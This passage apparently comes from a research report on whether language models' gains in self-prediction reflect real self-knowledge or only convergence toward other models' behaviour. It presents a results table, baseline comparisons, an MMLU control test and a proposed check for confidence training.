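| Gemma 4 31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

More than half of Llama's apparent gain in self-knowledge also appeared in a baseline predictor that never queried Llama, because Llama's behaviour had become more like that of other models. When the researchers trained Llama instead to predict features of its next reply, the baseline accounted for essentially the whole gain.

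Subtracting the baseline's gain from the self-prediction gain is only a rough correction. DeepSeek's self-prediction hardly improved, so most of the difference between its two gains comes from the baseline getting worse. A better test is whether self-prediction adds information beyond the baseline, and Blandfort and Pawar ran this test on untrained models. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions added a little information, with a partial correlation of 0.12. When they saw only a description of the situation, their predictions added nothing detectable. The small gain in the first case could come from a better reading of the questions instead of self-knowledge.

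In the control test on MMLU, a model's accuracy across subjects correlated at 0.83 with other models' average accuracy, but at only 0.43 with its own predictions, even when it was given the exact questions. The researchers estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model. A model's track record by broad subject therefore mostly reflects which subjects are hard for models in general. However, subject averages can hide larger differences on individual questions, which a trained head has to predict.

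The same check would be useful for confidence training. Researchers could predict the model's results, both before and after training, from the share of other models that answer each question correctly. If this baseline improves as much as the model's own score, the model has become more typical, and its better score is not evidence that it has learned anything about itself.
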